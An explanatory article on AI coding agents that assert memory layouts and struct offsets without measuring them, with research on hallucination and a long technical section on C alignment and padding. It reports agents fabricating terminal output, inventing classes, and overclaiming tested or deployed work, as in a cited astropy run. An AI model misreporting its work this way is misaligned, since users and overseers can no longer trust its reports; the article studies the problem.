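# When language-model agents guess memory layouts and offsets instead of measuring them

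## What is an unverified technical assertion?

An unverified technical assertion is a statement about software or hardware that a language-model agent presents as fact although nothing it has observed in the session supports it. The statement may well be true. For example, a program that drives a device, reads a binary file or calls C code has to know how the fields of a data structure are arranged in memory (the memory layout) and how many bytes separate the start of the structure from a given field (that field's offset). The program needs the exact values, which can differ between builds. A short command will usually show them, but models sometimes state them without checking.

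### The agent loop

An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives a task and proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. This proposal is known as a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before it proposes the next step. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as action, execution and observation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's post about its own coding agent, likewise describes a loop that coordinates user, model and tools. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the information available to the model at each turn as the task instructions, the history of earlier actions and results, and the current observation. Anything else the model writes about the machine is either drawn from training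 or inferred.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a log file that a C program writes straight from memory. The user says each record holds a 4-byte identifier, an 8-byte timestamp and a 2-byte length, in that order. The agent tells the user that the length starts at byte 12 and writes a parser that reads it from there. It got 12 by adding 4 and 8, without compiling the structure or looking at the file. That offset is right on 32-bit x86 Linux, but on 64-bit x86 Linux the compiler normally leaves four unused bytes before the timestamp, so the length starts at byte 16. There, the parser runs without an error but returns part of the timestamp as the length.

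### Support and truth

The missing observation makes the agent's statement unverified on both machines. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared agents' reports to developers with the session records, and separated claims that the evidence contradicts from claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond the evidence. They note that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, likewise define an "unverified claim" by its lack of evidence or credible support. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) also considers how easy a claim is to check, using the label "skipped cheap verification" for stating an easy-to-check guess as fact.

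Defining the behaviour this way is practical because anyone with the transcript can see whether the agent checked, without knowing the right answer. If the definition depended on whether the statement was true, applying it would require the measurement that the agent left out. The byte-12 statement would also pass on one computer and fail on another, although the agent did the same thing both times.

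The definition also does not depend on what the model "believes". Liang and colleagues try to relate a model's beliefs to its assertions with a Bullshit Index, BI = 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation, over many statements, between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. When an answer is wrong, a low index suggests an honest mistake and a high index suggests indifference to the truth. The index helps explain a model's habits, but nobody can compute a correlation from one sentence about one field.

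A technical assertion does not always need a direct check to be adequately supported. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that an install command had generated a lock file. The file had been absent before, and the command had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim as the command's normal effect, while the automated detector flagged it because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The annotators' reading seems better for layouts too. C guarantees that the first field of a structure has offset 0, so an agent that has read the declaration can say so without compiling anything. The declaration also fixes the order of the later fields, but their exact offsets depend on the platform's rules.

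### Seen, remembered, guessed

An agent's claim can come from something it saw in the current session, something it retained from training, or a guess. Surge AI, a data vendor, used this division in a case study of three 2025 models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. All three worked on the same task from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. In that task, the Python astronomy library astropy ignored a user's number formats when it wrote a table to HTML, and the correct fix was two lines long.

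Gemini found the right file and printed it, but the terminal cut out the middle and displayed a warning. The model then wrote that it had reviewed the code, that the class `Html` was the writer, that its `write` method was the entry point, and that it inherited from `core.BaseWriter`, though none of this had appeared in the output. The class and method were right, according to Surge, probably because the library was in the model's training data, but `BaseWriter` did not exist. Over the following turns, Gemini invented a method for `BaseWriter` and then the method's body, and it stopped after 39 turns and 693 modified lines without a fix. Claude also assumed inheritance relationships that did not exist, but it investigated when its code raised errors. GPT-5 identified the gap in the output, read the missing part and fixed the bug on its first attempt.

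This is a single bug in a Python library, chosen because it was revealing, so it is weak evidence about how today's models compare. It is better evidence about the division itself, because Gemini stated its correct memories and its invention together in the same tone, and only checking the source could distinguish them. Tone is still not a safe guide with newer models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave a surprising number of confident answers about which it was unsure. Remembered and guessed values therefore both count as unverified, however different their odds of being right. Even an accurately remembered offset may belong to a different build.

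### Fabrication, false test reports and labelled assumptions

An agent that says "the length is at byte 12" gives no evidence for the claim. If it says "I compiled a test program and it printed 12" when no such program ran, it is fabricating evidence. Gemini also did this in the astropy run. It wrote shell commands and invented terminal output into its reasoning, and the output placed the same line of code at 365, then 364, then 362. The actual line was 440. Unverified assertion and fabrication can overlap, though. Anthropic describes fabrication as inventing key details that the model never observed, which could also cover `BaseWriter`, and the company applies both labels to some of its examples.

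A false report of testing is a claim about what the agent itself did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call it overclaiming when an agent's final response asserts an action or a level of completion that its own records contradict, regardless of the quality of the work. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, found six unsupported reports on newly created systems, and in four of them the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The byte-12 statement makes no claim about what the agent did, but it can lead to one. An agent may generate a sample file with the length at byte 12, read it back with its own parser, and call the parser verified. The agent did run that test, but the test could not have failed because the file and the parser rely on the same assumption. Yang and colleagues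 describe a similar case in which a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test against a mock client in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user it should start normally, but the real program hung.

A labelled assumption is not an unverified assertion. An agent that writes "I have assumed byte 12; the compiler can confirm it" claims no more than it knows. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Refusing the Impossible*. They gave models impossible requests, such as using a package that does not exist, and counted it as a hallucination when a model voiced doubt but wrote the code anyway. That standard suits their setting, where such code is always useless, but a provisional offset can be useful if the label stays with the number. If the caveat appears only in the chat and the source file contains a bare 12, the next person to read the file will see an assertion. A half-hearted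 hedge does not help much either. In the plugin case, the agent's "should" and its request to retry conveyed some doubt, but its closing assurance removed it.

### Where the published taxonomies would put a guessed offset

Researchers usually discuss errors of this sort as hallucination, and they disagree about what the word covers. Shan and colleagues give it a formal definition. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that an action a takes for granted, s the state of the workspace just before the action runs, and ψ(p, s) a probe that reports whether condition p holds. Then

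H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false },

and the action is a hallucinated tool call if this set is not empty. Importing a missing module qualifies. Faulty code that runs and merely fails the task does not, and the byte-12 parser is code of that kind.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) also uses a definition based on truth, judged against existing libraries, their interfaces and any context the user gave. The definition covers wrong data types and misdescriptions of interfaces that a library explicitly defines. A wrong offset is a borderline case, because a C header declares fields and their order but doesn't state their offsets.

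Dasu and colleagues distinguish ordinary errors from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in. By this test, an off-by-one bound is an ordinary error and an import of a nonexistent module is a hallucination. Changing an offset from 12 to 16 looks like a debugger's repair, since the record format is real. But they also list "a plausible but wrong constant" among the hallucinations that compile and run, and they have a category, factual, for code that works while a comment or the surrounding prose makes a false claim. Their scheme classifies a wrong offset in two ways, depending on whether the model only used the number or also stated that it was correct.

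*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether output is supported. Drawing on 60 papers, it defines code hallucination as plausible output that relies on fabricated, nonexistent or "context-unsupported" elements. It groups cases under factuality, faithfulness to the request, and compatibility with the environment.

In agents, Zhang and colleagues look for actions that are unfaithful to the instructions, the history or the observations. In one of their examples, an agent is asked something outside its task and answers "1-2 weeks", although nothing in its context supports that answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) has a category for tool calls with incorrect, omitted or fabricated parameters. The definitions apply to the byte-12 statement as follows.

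| Work | The guess is wrong | The guess is right by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Outside the definition, because the code runs | Outside |
| *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* | Hallucination only if the layout counts as part of the defined interface | Not a hallucination |
| Dasu and colleagues | Error, or factual hallucination if the model vouches for the number | Probably neither |
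| Gao and colleagues | Compatibility if another platform uses that offset, otherwise factuality | Arguably covered, as "context-unsupported" |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hallucination, like the invented time estimate | Unclear: they treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones |
| *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* | Covered if the number goes into a tool call | Arguably covered, as a fabricated parameter |
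| Yang and colleagues | Incorrect technical rule, if it appears in a work report | Support gap |
| Liang and colleagues | Unverified claim | Unverified claim |
| Anthropic | Skipped cheap verification | Skipped cheap verification |

Published hallucination rates are therefore a poor proxy for the rate of unverified assertions. Most exclude guesses that happen to be correct, and the strictest also exclude wrong values in code that runs. Few of the cases behind them are low-level. Shan and colleagues drew their preliminary data from Python repositories. Dasu and colleagues' benchmark includes nonexistent C headers and build flags, but these are names, which a lookup can refute, not numbers.

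### Four hard cases

If the log file comes from a 32-bit x86 machine, the agent's 12 is correct and the user loses nothing. The statement is still unverified, because the agent had no way to tell which of the two machines the file came from, and neither does a reader of its report. A later check can confirm the value from then on, but it doesn't make the earlier statement a finding.

Outdated documentation is a harder case because the agent did check a source. Suppose it read the vendor's format description, which puts the length at byte 12, but the vendor has since inserted a field. The session supports "the description puts the length at byte 12". It does not support "the length is at byte 12 in this file" without evidence that the description applies to the version that wrote the file. The survey of agent hallucinations would count either claim as a hallucination, since it includes decisions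 that rest on misleading documentation. Judging claims by their support is fairer to an agent that names its source and the source's version, and it helps the user know where to look when the parser fails.

A measurement supports a claim about the thing measured, so a value can be measured and still be unverified for the machine that will use it. For example, an agent might compile the structure on a 64-bit laptop, get 16, and write 16 into firmware for a 32-bit board, where the value is unverified. Yang and colleagues found this pattern, in which an agent credits real results from one state of the work to another, in 12 of their 339 classified claims. In one, the agent reported production "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that named an older version. Human teams make this mistake too. Anthropic found that its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language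 model had run on whichever processor the cloud assigned. On a fixed processor configuration, the speedup for Claude Mythos Preview was 60.81 times, up from 42.42 times.

The last case involves a subagent, a second model instance that does part of the main agent's job. In a session from Yang and colleagues' collection, a subagent suggested that an audio component *might* not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component produced a stream without audio data, though no observation had isolated it as the cause. The main agent had observed only the subagent's message, which shows only that the subagent sent it. When Smyth and colleagues checked which files an agent had read, they pooled the subagents' tool records with the main agent's and counted a file if the main agent or a subagent had read a line of it. The same rule works for offsets. If the subagent's record shows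 that it printed the value from the right compiler, the main agent may report the value as measured. If the subagent only added 4 and 8, the number is still unsupported in the final report, and the same goes for an offset that an earlier session left in a notes file.

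## Why can memory layouts and offsets not be guessed safely?

As the log-file parser showed, the positions of a structure's fields depend on more than the fields' order and size. They also depend on the platform's rules and the build settings, so the same few lines of C can have several correct layouts.

### Size, alignment and padding

Every C type has a size, which is the number of bytes a value occupies, and an alignment, which restricts where a value may start. A value with alignment 4 may start at address 1,000 or 1,004 but not at 1,002. Processors generally read aligned values at least as fast as misaligned ones, and some cannot read misaligned values. Each platform has an application binary interface (ABI), which sets the sizes and alignments of types and how functions call each other. Compilers follow the ABI so that separately built parts of a program can share data.

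A C compiler places the fields of a structure in the order of their declaration. When the next free byte does not suit a field's alignment, the compiler skips ahead, and the unused bytes are padding. If the next free byte is e and the field has alignment a, the padding is

p = (a − (e mod a)) mod a,

and the field starts at e + p. After the last field, the compiler rounds the total size up to a multiple of the largest alignment in the structure, so that the next element of an array is aligned as well. Rust's *Type layout*, a chapter of that language's reference manual, sets out the same procedure, because Rust programs can request the C layout when they exchange data with C code. For Linux on 32-bit x86 processors, Lu, Kreitzer and colleagues (2015), in *System V Application Binary Interface Intel386 Architecture Processor Supplement*, give the rule in one sentence: each member goes to the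 lowest available offset with the appropriate alignment.

### One structure, three layouts

Consider this structure:

```c
struct sample {
    char    tag;
    int32_t id;
    char    flag;
    double  value;
    int16_t n;
};
```

A C structure with the fields `char tag`, `int32_t id`, `char flag`, `double value` and `int16_t n`, in that order, holds 1 + 4 + 1 + 8 + 2 = 16 bytes of data. On 64-bit x86 Linux, each of these types has an alignment equal to its size, so each field must start at a multiple of its own size. `tag` takes byte 0. The compiler skips three bytes to put `id` at offset 4, and `flag` follows at 8. The compiler then skips seven bytes to put `value` at 16. `n` takes bytes 24 and 25, and the compiler rounds the total size up to 32, a multiple of the largest alignment, so half of the structure is padding.

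On 32-bit x86 Linux, a `double` still has eight bytes but its alignment is only four, according to Lu and colleagues' table of types. `value` therefore moves to byte 12 and `n` to byte 20, and the size falls to 24. GCC's manual page *x86 Options* confirms the difference. The compiler's `-malign-double` setting aligns a `double` to eight bytes instead of four. It is on by default for 64-bit x86, but using it on 32-bit x86 departs from the published ABI.

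Programmers can also tell the compiler to leave out the padding, so that each field comes directly after the one before it. This packed layout is common for file headers and network messages.

| Build | `tag` | `id` | `flag` | `value` | `n` | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit x86 Linux | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 32-bit x86 Linux | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Packed, either platform | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 16 |

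The first three fields have the same offsets in both unpacked layouts, so a developer who tests a parser by printing `tag`, `id` and `flag` would see correct values with either set of offsets.

An agent that knows the rules can calculate every number in this table, and it can rely on the resulting offsets if it has observed the inputs. For five plain fields, the inputs are the target platform, the compiler's flags and any packing instruction in force. That instruction may be in a different file from the structure, because a `#pragma pack` line in one C header also applies to the headers that follow until another line cancels it. Larger structures also contain types defined in other headers and fields that exist only under certain build options, so calculating the offsets soon takes more work than running the short command that prints them.

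### Reading from the wrong byte

Suppose a 64-bit program has stored 1,000 in `id`, 1 in `flag` and 21.5 in `value`, and all the padding is zero. Another part of the program reads eight bytes from offset 6, where the packed layout would put `value`. It gets the upper two bytes of `id`, then `flag`, then five bytes of padding. x86 processors store the least significant byte first, so the sign and exponent of the resulting number come from the padding, and the number is about 3.2 × 10⁻³¹⁹ instead of 21.5.

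If the code reads from offset 12 instead, as on 32-bit Linux, it gets four bytes of padding followed by the first four bytes of `value`, which hold the least significant part of the fraction. For 21.5 these four bytes are all zero, because the number has a short binary form, and the code reads exactly 0. If `value` were 0.1, the code would read about −2.4 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. On a display with two decimal places, all three wrong results look like zero, the last one with a minus sign. If the field holds a sensor reading, a user might well suspect the sensor.

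The mistake may also look different each time. Lu and colleagues specify that the contents of padding are undefined, so the bytes may be left over from whatever used that memory before. A test that starts with freshly zeroed memory can give the same wrong answer every time, even when the program gives many different wrong answers in daily use.

The read may not cause a crash. The bytes belong to the program, so the operating system allows the read. Any eight bytes form a valid `double`, even if the result is an infinity or the special value for "not a number". The misaligned address does not cause a crash on x86 either. Lu and colleagues note that on 32-bit x86 a misaligned access may be slower but otherwise behaves the same as an aligned one, except for certain types of 16 bytes or more. Microsoft's *x64 software conventions* also permit access at any alignment and recommend natural alignment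 for speed.

*Unaligned Memory Accesses*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists other processors on which an unaligned access raises an exception, which the system may or may not be able to repair, and some that silently read something other than what the program requested. It describes the silent case as "a subtle code bug that is hard to detect". Even on processors that raise exceptions, a program can't rely on one to reveal a wrong offset, because many parsers copy the bytes one by one before interpreting them and so never make an unaligned access.

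Writing to the wrong offset damages other fields. Suppose `id` is 70,000 and `flag` is 1, and the faulty code stores 21.5 at offset 6. The first bytes of 21.5 are zeros, and they overwrite the upper half of `id` and all of `flag`. This changes `id` to 4,464 and `flag` to 0, but leaves `value` unchanged. Whoever investigates will start with the code that handles identifiers, even though that code is correct.

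An error in the record size accumulates across an array. If a reader steps through 32-byte records 24 bytes at a time, its second record starts at the `n` field of the first. The record boundaries line up again every 96 bytes, so one in four of the records it reads has the right `tag`, `id` and `flag`. A spot check could easily land on one of these and miss the error.

### What else changes a layout

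The platform's name does not determine the width of every type. `long` takes eight bytes under GCC's setting for 64-bit x86 code, but Microsoft's *Scalar Types* lists both `int` and `long` as four bytes. If the example structure used `long id` instead of `int32_t id`, its Windows layout would still match the first row of the table. On 64-bit Linux, `id` would start at 8, `flag` at 16, `value` at 24 and `n` at 32, for a total of 40 bytes, even though the source code and the kind of processor are the same. Pointer width also differs between 32-bit and 64-bit builds, and GCC's `-mx32` mode combines 64-bit x86 instructions with 32-bit pointers.

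Compilers also differ in how they lay out bit-fields, which are fields with a width set in bits. For example, a structure might have a four-bit field of type `char` followed by a four-bit field of type `int`. On x86 Linux, GCC puts both in the first byte, and the structure takes four bytes. Microsoft's method, described in the GCC manual, combines neighbouring bit-fields only if their declared types have the same size, so the second field starts at offset 4 and the structure takes eight bytes.

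Compiler flags can change a layout without changing the source. For example, `-malign-double` gives a 32-bit Linux build the 64-bit offsets from the table. A `long double` takes 12 bytes by default on 32-bit x86 Linux, 16 on 64-bit x86 Linux, and 8 with Android's 32-bit C library, but GCC has flags that override these sizes. According to GCC's manual, structures from builds with different settings are not compatible.

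New compiler versions occasionally change the layout rules as well. *Darwin gcc 3.3 sizeof of C++ structures with long long ints*, a thread on a GCC mailing list, includes a C++ macro that adds an alignment attribute to the first member of certain structures that inherit from another structure. According to the comment above it, the macro is needed because of an incompatible alignment change in GCC 3 on Linux. This is a weaker reason for doubt than the others, because the case is old and compiler developers try to avoid such breaks. It matters most to someone who works with old binaries.

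#### Rust may reorder the fields

C keeps fields in their declared order, but Rust's default layout may not. According to Rust's reference manual, fields are aligned and do not overlap, but the layout can change with each compilation. For the example structure, a Rust compiler could put `value` at 0, `id` at 8, `n` at 12, `tag` at 14 and `flag` at 15. This layout has no padding and takes 16 bytes, the same as the packed C layout, so a programmer who compared only the total sizes would wrongly conclude that the two layouts matched.

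Rust lets the compiler reorder a structure's fields to save memory. Rust's guide to low-level programming gives the example of a structure with a two-byte counter followed by two fields whose types the programmer chooses later. In declared order, the structure needs eight bytes if those fields take two and four bytes, but 12 if they take four and two, because padding is then added in two places. A compiler that can reorder the fields fits both versions into eight bytes. The guide also notes that Rust doesn't guarantee identical layouts for two structures with identical field lists, although in practice there is no reason for them to differ. An agent that passes a Rust structure to C code has to request the C layout explicitly.

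#### Library versions and kernel configurations

Library developers can change a structure's layout by adding a field. Suppose a new version of a library inserts an `int32_t` named `mode` between `flag` and `value`. On 64-bit Linux, `mode` fits into the padding at byte 12, and `value` stays at 16. On 32-bit Linux, `mode` takes byte 12 and pushes `value` from 12 to 16. A program built against the old header would still find `value` on 64-bit Linux but not on 32-bit Linux. Even on 64-bit Linux, the new library might read `mode` from bytes that the old program left undefined. Careful developers avoid these problems by adding fields only at the end or by hiding the structure from callers, but an agent cannot assume that they did.

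The layout of a Linux kernel structure can vary widely between versions. *LOGICMEM* (Qi, Qu and Yin, 2022) examines `task_struct`, the kernel's record of a running process. Investigators who have a copy of a computer's memory need the offsets in this structure to list the processes and identify malicious ones. The researchers compared the source code of 47 major kernel versions, from 3.3 to 5.5. Over that span, developers added 146 fields to `task_struct` and deleted 66, while the structure had 213 fields on average.

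About 97.6% of the fields stayed the same from one version to the next. A model could learn that `task_struct` contains a process identifier called `pid` and be right about every version in the study. The offset of `pid` is much less stable, because one new field near the top of the structure can move everything below it.

Even the same kernel version has many layouts, because whoever builds the kernel turns options on and off, and some options add fields. In an example that Qi and colleagues print from their memory copy, `tgid`, a four-byte identifier, starts at offset 2164, the pointer `real_parent` at 2176 and the pointer `parent` at 2184. The eight bytes between `tgid` and `real_parent` hold a guard value against certain attacks, which exists only if the builder turned on the corresponding option. Without it, all else unchanged, `real_parent` would start at 2168 and `parent` at 2176,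 so someone who assumed the wrong layout could mistake one pointer for the other.

A tool that carried over 2176 for `real_parent` would then read `parent`. That field is a valid pointer to a process, normally the same one `real_parent` points to, because Linux keeps the two fields equal unless a debugger is attached. The tool would be right for almost every process and wrong for those under a debugger, which may be the ones an investigator cares about.

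Builders can also have the compiler shuffle the fields of some structures at random, to defend against attackers who rely on known offsets. Even the source code then doesn't show the order of those fields in memory. Qi and colleagues conclude that no collection of ready-made layouts can work for all Linux kernels.

Their results also include one small structure, `vfsmount`, that did not change in any of the 47 versions and that no build option affects. Its three fields start at offsets 0, 8 and 16 on a 64-bit machine, so a model that recited those offsets would have been right throughout the period. But a remembered offset does not indicate whether its structure is stable. Somebody had to compare the versions to find out that `vfsmount` was stable and `task_struct` was not.

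### Files, devices and graphics processors

Offsets in some file formats are safer to recall than offsets in a memory structure. In every valid PNG image, the width starts at byte 16 of the file because the format's specification fixes its position. Recall is riskier when a program writes its structures to disk exactly as they lie in memory, because the file then has the layout of the build that produced it. GCC's manual notes that GCC and Microsoft's compiler can lay out packed structures and bit-fields differently, which matters when programs exchange them "as data in a file". An agent on Linux that compiles the right declaration with GCC may therefore still get the wrong offset for a file from Windows.

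A device's register map lists the offsets at which a driver can read the device's status or send it commands. The 16550, a widely copied serial-port controller, reports its line status in register 5. On a PC the registers are one byte apart, so the status is at offset 5. Many embedded chips contain a compatible controller with its registers four bytes apart, which puts the status at offset 20. Even a model that knows the 16550 perfectly needs to know the spacing on the particular board. Using the wrong offset can also change the device's state, even when the driver only reads. Reading register 0 of a 16550 normally removes a received byte from the queue, so a misplaced read can permanently lose data.

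Drivers and ordinary programs on Linux also exchange structures, often through requests called ioctls. Linux kernel documentation's *ioctl based interfaces* gives the example of a structure with a 32-bit field, then a 64-bit field, then another 32-bit field. On 64-bit x86, it has four bytes of padding after the first field and four more at the end, but on 32-bit x86 it has none. A 64-bit kernel that runs 32-bit programs therefore needs extra code to translate between the two layouts.

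To prevent this problem, the Linux kernel documentation's *botching up ioctls* advises developers of graphics processor (GPU) drivers to use only fixed-size integers, align everything naturally and declare padding as explicit fields. With a declared four-byte filler after each 32-bit field, the structure above has the same layout on both kinds of x86. An agent that added up the sizes of the declared fields would then get the right offsets, but only because the driver's developers had followed the advice.

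Data that a program passes to the GPU can follow other layout rules. In std140, a standard layout for data shared with OpenGL graphics code, each element of an array of four-byte numbers takes up 16 bytes, compared with four in C. If a C program copies such an array into the shared buffer unchanged, the GPU reads its second element from byte 16, where C stored the fifth. The picture may be distorted or the lighting slightly off, even though neither the C program nor the graphics code has performed an illegal operation.

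### Which mistakes get reported?

Software can report a wrong guess only if something checks it against the truth. A C compiler checks each field name against the structure's declaration, so an invented field name stops the build. If the code instead adds 12 to an address and reads a `double` there, the compiler treats this as ordinary arithmetic and has nothing to check the 12 against. The table shows what usually happens with several common mistakes.

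| Mistake | Usual result |
|---|---|
| A field name that does not exist | The compiler reports an error |
| A library function that does not exist | The compiler or the linker reports an error |
| A Rust reference to a misaligned field in a packed structure | The compiler reports an error |
| A structure of the wrong size in a Linux ioctl | The kernel usually rejects the request |
| A misaligned read on a strict processor | An exception, a slow repair or a silent wrong read |
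| A wrong offset written as a plain number | No error |
| An incorrect copy of a C structure in Python or Rust | No error |
| Two parts of a program built with different alignment flags | No error |

An ioctl call can catch a wrong structure size because Linux programs normally encode the size in the request number. If a 32-bit program uses the unpadded structure from the kernel documentation, it encodes 16 bytes, but the structure is 24 bytes on a 64-bit kernel, so a driver without translation code rejects the request. This check covers only the size, so if a program sends 24 bytes with two fields swapped, the number still matches and the driver accepts the contents.

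Copies of C structures in other languages need particular care because agents routinely write them to call C code from Python or Rust. The Rust compiler checks the copy against Rust's own rules and doesn't read the C header. If the original has a `long` and the copy has a 32-bit integer, the code compiles on both 64-bit Linux and Windows but is correct only on Windows. The linker, which joins the compiled parts of a program, doesn't catch the mismatch either. For C code, it matches functions by name and usually ignores the layout of the structures they receive, which is also why parts built with different alignment flags link without an error. Programmers can add a compile-time check of the expected offset, but the check must refer to the original C declaration and run under the settings of the real build.

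The field's type affects how soon a wrong offset is noticed. A wrong offset for a pointer often produces an address that the program is not allowed to access, and the resulting crash shows which line is at fault. `real_parent` is an exception because the neighbouring field was also a valid pointer. Wrong offsets for counts, lengths, timestamps and measurements don't cause this kind of crash, since almost any bytes form an acceptable number. The log-file parser's length field has only two bytes, so even a wrong value lies between 0 and 65,535, which is a believable size for a log entry.

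## Why do models guess when they could look?

The agent in the log-file example could have compiled the structure and printed the offset within seconds, but instead it added 4 and 8. Research on hallucination suggests several possible reasons. A familiar pattern from training may override the details of the case, and most tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. The model may also have only a weak signal of its own uncertainty, or one that hardly affects its answer, and it may rely on a written description over what it can observe. The experiments behind these explanations used puzzles, terminal sessions, ordinary programs and questions about people, so applying the explanations to offsets is an inference.

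### Familiar answers from training

A language model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, in a stage known as pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. They compare writing with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test set that is half valid statements and half plausible errors. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Its error rate when it writes then satisfies

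err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err_iiv is the share of the test set that it misjudges, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. A model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will therefore write false ones.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

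err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The offsets in one particular kernel build are like birthdays in that they may appear in the training data once or never. The bound is weaker for offsets because 2/m is larger, where m is the number of plausible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, which makes 2/m about 0.005, but an offset may have only four, which makes it 0.5. A model can also learn the rules that determine the offsets in a simple structure.

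The theory also works poorly for values that differ between builds. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no separate notion of truth, and a statement is a fact if it belongs to the distribution of training documents. "The length is at byte 12" may be correct in a manual for a 32-bit system but false for the user's file. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition of error leaves out cases that depend on context outside the prompt. A question about an offset is such a case if it doesn't name the build.

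Missing knowledge is only part of the problem. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also go wrong when they have the relevant facts. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. The models had no tools and saw either the two names alone or the names with both scientists' profiles. Separate questions tested whether the models knew the facts needed to decide. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for low thinking effort and the second for high, except for DeepSeek, where the figures are for its chat and reasoning models.

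| Model | Wrong, names only | Wrong, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% / 3.2% | 0% / 0% | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 0% / 0% | 58% / 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 0.2% / 0% | 61% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 3.4% / 0% | 55% / 45% |

The researchers attribute many of these errors to shortcuts, in which a strong association from training outweighs the decisive detail in the prompt. For example, when a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The byte-12 mistake could have the same cause. A model may state the alignment rule correctly when asked, yet add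 up the field sizes when it writes a parser because that step is more familiar.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are links between a particular person and a particular attribute. The equivalent in low-level code would be a link between a structure's name and the offsets that usually appear with it. Frequency alone would be too simple an explanation, because the data contradict a plain preference for the famous. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. In the researchers' mathematical account, the odds of the shortcut answer depend on how often each association occurred in pretraining. But the derivation assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

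In the profiles condition, where the prompt contained the relevant facts, six of the eight model settings made no errors. Measuring an offset gives an agent the same advantage, but the agent has to run a command first.

### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through this stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this binary grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores 0. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined used binary grading. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the source of the astropy task, where a patch either passes the unit tests or fails. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of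 the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026.

The strength of the incentive to guess depends on the type of question. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), even a blind guess beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test, but on an open question a guess helps only if the model has some signal better than noise. An offset has few plausible values, so it is close to multiple choice. The paper also argues that the habit of guessing spreads to new tasks when developers use a benchmark that rewards it as a training reward. It cites a result by Yin that links training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to hallucinated tool use.

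Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If q is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a positive expected score when

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. Binary grading corresponds to t = 0. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2. At t = 0.9, a model that is 80% sure loses one point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

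In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala described his work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility: Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some experimental support. It reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but not that today's benchmarks cause the guessing, because developers need not train their models on the scores they publish.

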